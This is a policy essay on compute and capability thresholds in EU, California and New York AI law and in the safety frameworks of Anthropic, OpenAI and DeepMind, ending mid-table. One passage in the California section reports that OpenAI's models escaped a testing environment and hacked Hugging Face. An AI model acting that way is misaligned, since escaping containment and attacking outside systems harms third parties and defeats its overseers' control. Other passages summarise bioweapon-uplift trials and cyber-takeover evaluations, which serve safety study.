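Export limits on chips are based on how fast a chip can work. The thresholds in AI laws in the European Union, California and New York are instead based on the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer takes on extra duties if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP in the European Union or 10^26 in the two states, but none of these laws bans a model for exceeding the threshold.

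### Counting the operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns by predicting text that developers have split into tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

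training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

An auditor can check the total by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, and how long they ran. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, though large training runs often achieve only about 40 percent of that. At that rate, 16,000 H100s would need 66 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

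Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure 18 times too high and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

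### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order didn't explain either figure, and both were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own.

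Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The general threshold was nearly five times as high, so it probably covered no existing model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

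European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations less than six weeks after Biden's order. The European Commission explained that this figure covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well enough. The preamble to the EU's AI Act calls compute an approximation of capability and says the threshold should change as the technology does.

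The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP to include the best models that existed at the time, much as the US chip rule set its threshold to include the A100. The US set its training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, high enough to exclude those models. Neither government based its number on an estimate of how dangerous a model trained with that much compute would be.

### The European rules

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP or will do so. The law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", so the developer must evaluate it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

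A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not dangerous despite its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, points out that the California and New York laws have no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

The Commission can also change the number, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It had apparently not done so by early December 2026. It could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

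In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that added a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for deciding which models count as "general-purpose". Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. The Commission based the figure on the Act's preamble, which gives a model with a billion parameters as an example of a general-purpose one. By the formula above, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model of that size on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had suggested 10^22 in a draft three months earlier.

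Under the guidelines, a company that further trains a finished model also becomes responsible for the new model if its own training uses more than a third of the original's compute. For the model in the worked example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that can't find out the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

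The Commission expected that few modifications would at first reach a third of the original model's training compute. The rule is a reasonable way to decide who did most of the work of building a model, but it is a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology, that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. A developer that crosses this threshold counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only large developers have the fullest duties, which include publishing a framework for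 managing catastrophic risks. A smaller company that crosses only the compute threshold must publish a shorter report.

Legislators had earlier considered an amendment with a $100 million revenue threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the amendment would avoid overburdening smaller startups.

The compute figure came from an earlier bill, SB 1047, which combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

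SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to enact them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It also has to follow federal definitions where they suit the law's purpose.

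The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 measured company size by spending, and covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. The compute figure is in the statute, so revising it would probably take another vote. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it yet. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

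In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later blamed the compute threshold, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

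A lower compute threshold might not have been enough to require a report, because SB 53 generally treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if somebody dies or is injured.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), but the 10^26 threshold did not change.

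### Compute as a first filter

The main argument for compute thresholds is that developers know how much compute they will use before training begins, because they have to reserve chips and plan a budget. In comments on a draft of the report by Bommasani and colleagues, the legal research group LawAI called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommended following them with capability evaluations.

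Doctors use the same two-step approach when they order a test before deciding on treatment. A compute threshold only has to include nearly all dangerous models without including so many others that the second step becomes unmanageable. False alarms also do less harm when the duty is light. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about risks for future policy, and a model doesn't have to be dangerous to provide useful evidence.

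A compute limit also exempts most small companies, because large training runs are expensive. If a developer rents H100s for $2 an hour and runs them at 40 percent of their top speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. Many startups can afford the smaller run, but few can afford the larger one.

Supporters also say compute is hard to dispute, which is true only for a regulator who can inspect a developer's records, because companies usually keep their compute secret from competitors. Epoch AI rates only 9 of its 33 estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, the method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model from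 the Chinese company Alibaba that had used 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly putting it above the European threshold of 10^25.

### What compute misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a common scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute needed would drop below California's threshold almost at once and below Europe's after about 15 months.

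The calculation is less reliable for small developers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new method makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A small company therefore can't assume it will catch up at the same sixfold rate.

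Reinforcement learning also weakens the connection between compute and capability. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). But their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than its GPT-4.5, 149 to 137, even though GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text.

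California counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold simply by moving work there from pretraining. But the law counts operations in both stages equally, even though an operation in one may add much more capability than an operation in the other.

None of the laws counts the compute a model uses after training. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same.

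A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original bill had a separate provision for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. California's definition doesn't specify whether the larger model's compute counts towards the smaller one's total.

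### How many models are over the thresholds

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 are probably below that level, but Epoch can't rule out that they reached it. The list runs only to mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 must be higher. In 2024, about two models a month crossed 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

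Far fewer had passed 10^26. They include Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch labels the second estimate speculative. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure would be about 10 if growth were slower, or about 80 if it were faster. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

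These projections assumed that leading developers would keep using more compute for each new generation of models, which was already in some doubt. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described reports that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from scaling up the first stage of training.

### The Claude models under 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification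 that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

The available evidence points more towards efficiency than strategic clustering as the reason the company trained its models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure could still be a sign of clustering, because a company that wanted to avoid California's threshold would also stay below that level.

Anthropic said that many of its models had used considerably less compute than the 10^26 limit. If the models were clustering at the limit, they would be just below it, as Nvidia's chips were just below the export limits, because a company doesn't need to give up half its permitted compute to comply.

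Anthropic also had little commercial reason to hold back a leading model to avoid SB 53's duties. These consist mostly of publishing documents and reporting incidents, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Besides, a developer becomes subject to the law's general duties as soon as it begins training one model above 10^26. Anthropic said only that "most" of its models were below that level, and a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that its largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, were above it.

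Finally, Anthropic supported SB 53 with its 10^26 threshold, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A company that had arranged its training to stay under 10^26 would be unlikely to ask for a threshold ten times lower, although it might if it expected the change to burden its rivals more.

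Exact compute figures for each model from several developers, including models planned before SB 53 passed, could settle the question. If developers were avoiding the threshold, many models would fall between about 0.9 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations, and few would fall just above. Outside estimates can't show this because they can be off by a factor of two, which is far wider than that range. With exact figures, even a dozen models might be enough, since four product specifications were enough to show what Nvidia was doing.

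Investigators would also have to check what developers left out of their reported compute totals. Most of the French firms that reported 49 employees had not changed their size, and an AI developer could similarly lower its reported total by not counting discarded training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Records of chip use would show whether the total was complete, and planning documents would show whether a developer had stopped training early because of the law or because further training was not worth the cost.

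The disclosure poses a problem for the Department of Technology, whose first review is due within weeks. The law requires the department to keep the definition of a frontier model up to date so that it applies to models "at the frontier", but according to Anthropic, some of those models now fall outside it. The disclosure also worries people who hope countries could enforce an AI agreement by monitoring large groups of chips, since smaller amounts of compute are easier to hide.

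### Raising the number or lowering it

Epoch's projections are a reason to raise a compute threshold over time, while the efficiency estimates are a reason to lower it. The choice depends on what compute is a proxy for. A threshold meant to capture a dangerous level of ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. One meant to cover only the few largest training runs has to rise as those runs grow, by 4.6-fold a year in Epoch's central projection.

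| Purpose of the threshold | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the same level of ability | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Cover only the largest training runs | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 760. The choice between indexing bank thresholds to inflation or to growth raises the same question about what a threshold is for, but that gap takes decades to matter.

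A federal bill that Anthropic drafted sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOPs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that this would eventually cover much smaller companies, which can less easily afford to comply. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, 100 times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

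Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that some models that advanced the frontier had used less than a tenth of 10^27 FLOP, which undercut that comparison. But Sacks's concern about startups is reasonable, because training with 10^25 FLOP can cost as little as $14 million. A minimum company size would address much of that concern.

### Rank, spending and company size

A relative threshold would adjust without anyone having to update a figure. Epoch AI defines a frontier model in its database as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. It has also counted models that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and historically a typical year had three. Either definition would keep the number of covered models manageable.

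But a developer can't work out its rank without knowing its competitors' compute, which they keep secret. A model could also drop out of the top ten because other companies had trained larger ones, even though it was as dangerous as before. And the disclosure about Claude suggests that the models that use the most compute aren't always the most capable. A bill introduced by California's attorney general and a state senator avoids this last problem by covering the five fastest-moving AI labs instead, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), but somebody would have to measure how fast each lab is moving.

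Spending is easier to audit than rank because developers keep invoices. But $100 million buys more compute as chips get cheaper, so a fixed spending threshold covers fewer models of a given size over time. Like a compute threshold, it can also miss capable models that fall below it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the leading models of 2024, but Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would put it well under a $100 million threshold.

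Revenue is even simpler, and changes in training methods don't affect it. A revenue threshold also makes companies less tempted to cut a model's training short, since a company with $500 million in sales is unlikely to give them up to avoid publishing a safety framework. But revenue doesn't measure what a company is building. A new lab could raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before selling anything. California partly covers this case by giving such a lab lighter duties once it passes 10^26, so the gap is widest for an efficient newcomer that stays below both thresholds.

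### Two models withdrawn without a published number

The most forceful US action on frontier models so far doesn't seem to have used a compute threshold. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the agencies then had to design a voluntary process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The government could get access up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90.

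Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Neither the withdrawal nor the testing system appears to have depended on a published number. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, The Information reported.

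Keeping a threshold secret prevents developers from designing a model to fall just below it. The classified test also measures an ability that worries the government, while compute is only a loose proxy for that ability. If officials had relied on 10^26 FLOP, an efficient model with the same ability could have avoided review.

But companies can't plan around a threshold they don't know, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal arbitrary and suggested that it had more to do with the administration's long-running feud with Anthropic than with the model. The administration could have responded by publishing a test score and the level it considered dangerous, though this might have revealed something about the model's capabilities to attackers. The order lets a developer ask in advance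 whether its model qualifies, which reduces the uncertainty for a company willing to show the government its model before release.

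## Biological and cyber capability thresholds at AI companies

The classified cyber test that President Trump ordered in June 2026 measures what a model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have judged their own models on a similar basis since 2023, and Google DeepMind has done so since 2024. Each company writes its own capability thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them.

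### The current wording

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the three companies' thresholds side by side. The table below condenses them and uses Anthropic's newer wording:

| Company and version | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | **Non-novel:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. **Novel:** can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | None |
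| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | **High:** gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. **Critical:** lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the technical work without human help | **High:** automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
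| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise its framework, but OpenAI was still applying the 2025 definitions in September. Anterola and colleagues were using DeepMind's third version in July.

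None of these thresholds specifies a numerical cutoff for test scores. Whether a model has crossed one depends on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", so the thresholds are standards in Kaplow's terms. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says the framework also gives no details of the tests.

The companies' numbers are in footnotes and definitions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a novel weapon must be able to cause consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars, and the scarce experts might number in the hundreds, according to the same policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

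Some of the footnotes and definitions also fix a baseline year. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel weapons. A fixed baseline shows gains that accumulate across models. If each new model made a novice 20 percent more capable than the previous one did, no model would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but after five models the novice would be about 2.5 times as capable as at the start.

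### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its threshold for help with weapons was close to the current one for non-novel weapons.

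Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card, the developer's report of its test results. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

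| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1.0 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 |

Anthropic expected an uplift of 2.8 times or less to add minimal risk, and an uplift of five times or more to add significant risk. Opus 4 fell just below the lower cutoff, which it would have reached with a score of 70 percent. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on the scores of both the control group and the Opus 4 group, so the true uplift could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 times, a range that includes both cutoffs.

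Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for every earlier model but decided that it could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the stronger safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed it. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards. According to the cost formula, a trigger should work this way, because unnecessary filters do far less harm than missing a model that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic also acted even though the result was just on the favourable side of the threshold, which is the opposite of clustering.

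The cutoffs are harder to defend. Anthropic said they came from its threat models of total added risk, but the system card didn't include the calculation. A plan that scores 2.5 times as high doesn't make an attack 2.5 times as likely to succeed. The control group scored 25 percent, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, below the upper cutoff. Like the four-fifths ratio, the measure depends heavily on how well the comparison group does.

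Eight days before the release, Anthropic also changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company's reason was that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but the company relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

Some of the filters also did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, eleven months after the release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

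### Weak elicitation and buffers

A test can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If the model fails, the testers may have used it badly. Suppose a model solves a task in 20 percent of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will usually record a failure, but a user who lets it try ten times and can recognise a correct answer will succeed 89 percent of the time.

Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had made this kind of mistake. Some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and having the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because rushed testing had produced worse elicitation.

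Companies can allow for such errors with a buffer, by acting when test results are still well below the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Its tests were meant to flag a model with one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Anthropic planned to test again after each fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly passed would have reached two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next test.

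In one domain, however, Anthropic never designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could confidently predict how a model's abilities would grow with compute. The 2024 revision replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate future progress. DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on its tests, meant to warn it before a model reaches the level of concern. OpenAI has used cautious classification as a buffer. In 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High for biology while saying it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

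### The February 2026 rewrite

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do but says it cannot commit to alone.

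Anthropic argued that society's risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The two lists differ noticeably for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that any company whose model crosses this threshold protect the model even against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

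The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it needs to.
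- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. "Highly capable" also refers only to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger any promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

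In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. The complaint is fair, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors don't pause, and that is when the new policy releases Anthropic from it. The company did add some checks. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its board and an independent trust must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

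OpenAI had added its own competitor clause in April 2025. AiNews reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. DeepMind's framework has a milder version, which states that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers provide similar ones.

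Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, others face pressure to do the same. Competitor clauses make this easier. If two companies have them, either can cite the other's relaxation as grounds for its own, and safeguards at both can decline without either company violating its policy. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

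### A new threshold for novel weapons

Under Anthropic's February policy, a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In April, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, taken at face value, this described "many models already". It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because a very literal reading did not match the risks it was worried about. It said it would probably revise the wording.

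The revision took effect on 26 May. To cross the threshold, a model now has to replace expertise that a team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is much harder than providing significant help. But the required damage fell from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. Overall, the change probably made the threshold harder to reach, since many models would have crossed the old one on a literal reading and Anthropic did not think any had crossed the new one.

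Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. A model might, for example, make a team of ordinary scientists much faster. Anthropic still had a good reason for the change, because a threshold that many harmless models exceed gives no useful warning. But the company first declined to apply the old wording and then replaced it, and neither step required an outsider's agreement.

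The new threshold is also difficult to test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic's conclusion that the model did not meet the threshold rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with it. The model had failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and technical advice with an appropriate degree of confidence. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for this threshold was from May.

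Exercises with people test something closer to the real danger than a quiz does, but they are slow and expensive, and outsiders can't easily repeat them. Their results also depend on what the experts running them consider good judgement. Anthropic has had similar trouble with the lower threshold. In April it wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes that threshold, although it has kept the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

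### Cyberattacks with and without a threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The 2026 rewrite dropped the category. The company defines catastrophic risk as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles other risks through separate policies. Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice a risk report has to cover them.

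Two releases in April 2026 show the difference a threshold makes. The UK AI Security Institute had built a simulated corporate network that a model can take over only by completing 32 steps. The success counts below are those that Anterola and colleagues collected, for runs in which a model could write up to 100 million tokens. The last column gives the success rates that are statistically compatible with each count, at the 95 percent level:

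| Model | Released | Complete takeovers | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber, added safeguards, and restricted some uses to approved customers. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing. A company without a threshold can still take precautions, and may be as careful as one that has a threshold, but outsiders have no published commitment to judge its decision against.

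The table also shows that ten attempts can establish little, since an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded only three takeovers in ten. Results also depend on the token budget. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign that the gains were levelling off, so two testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model by choosing different budgets.

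On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, its highest level, in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

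Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also watched it find new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI did not publish a score that would have separated High from Critical, and a perfect score can't show how far beyond the threshold a model is.

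OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The Critical threshold is therefore a trigger for further precautions, although its name suggests a hard limit. Crossing it delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks and led to new safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the attempts that Astra does not refuse.

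### Starting from harm

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a less arbitrary way to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of how harm happens to estimate what level of ability would produce that much risk. It would base its everyday decisions on the resulting threshold, because risk estimates are too unreliable to use directly. Officials set limits on workplace chemicals in a similar way, by dividing an acceptable risk by the risk per part per million.

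California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act offer a possible starting point. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are partly the result of bargaining. New York's legislature had passed a version with a threshold of 100 people, and California's vetoed SB 1047 had used $500 million. The figures are also far below those in the companies' own definitions, since OpenAI's "severe harm" starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.

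A risk threshold needs a likelihood as well as a severity, but SB 53's figures specify only severity. For likelihood, the law requires only that a risk be "foreseeable and material", with no number to distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths from a one-in-ten chance. SB 53 also sets no common capability threshold. As Anterola and colleagues point out, it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, whatever thresholds that framework contains.

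### A cyber estimate of $68 billion a year

Anterola and colleagues tried to complete the calculation. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3 percent, neither change looks dramatic, but the expected harm rises by 80 percent to $180 million. AI is responsible for the additional $80 million.

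For the real estimate, they started from a figure of $500 billion a year for global damage from cybercrime without AI. They divided it among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. Their answer was $67.9 billion a year, of which $49.65 billion came from common crimes such as phishing. Several assumptions make a large difference:

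| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
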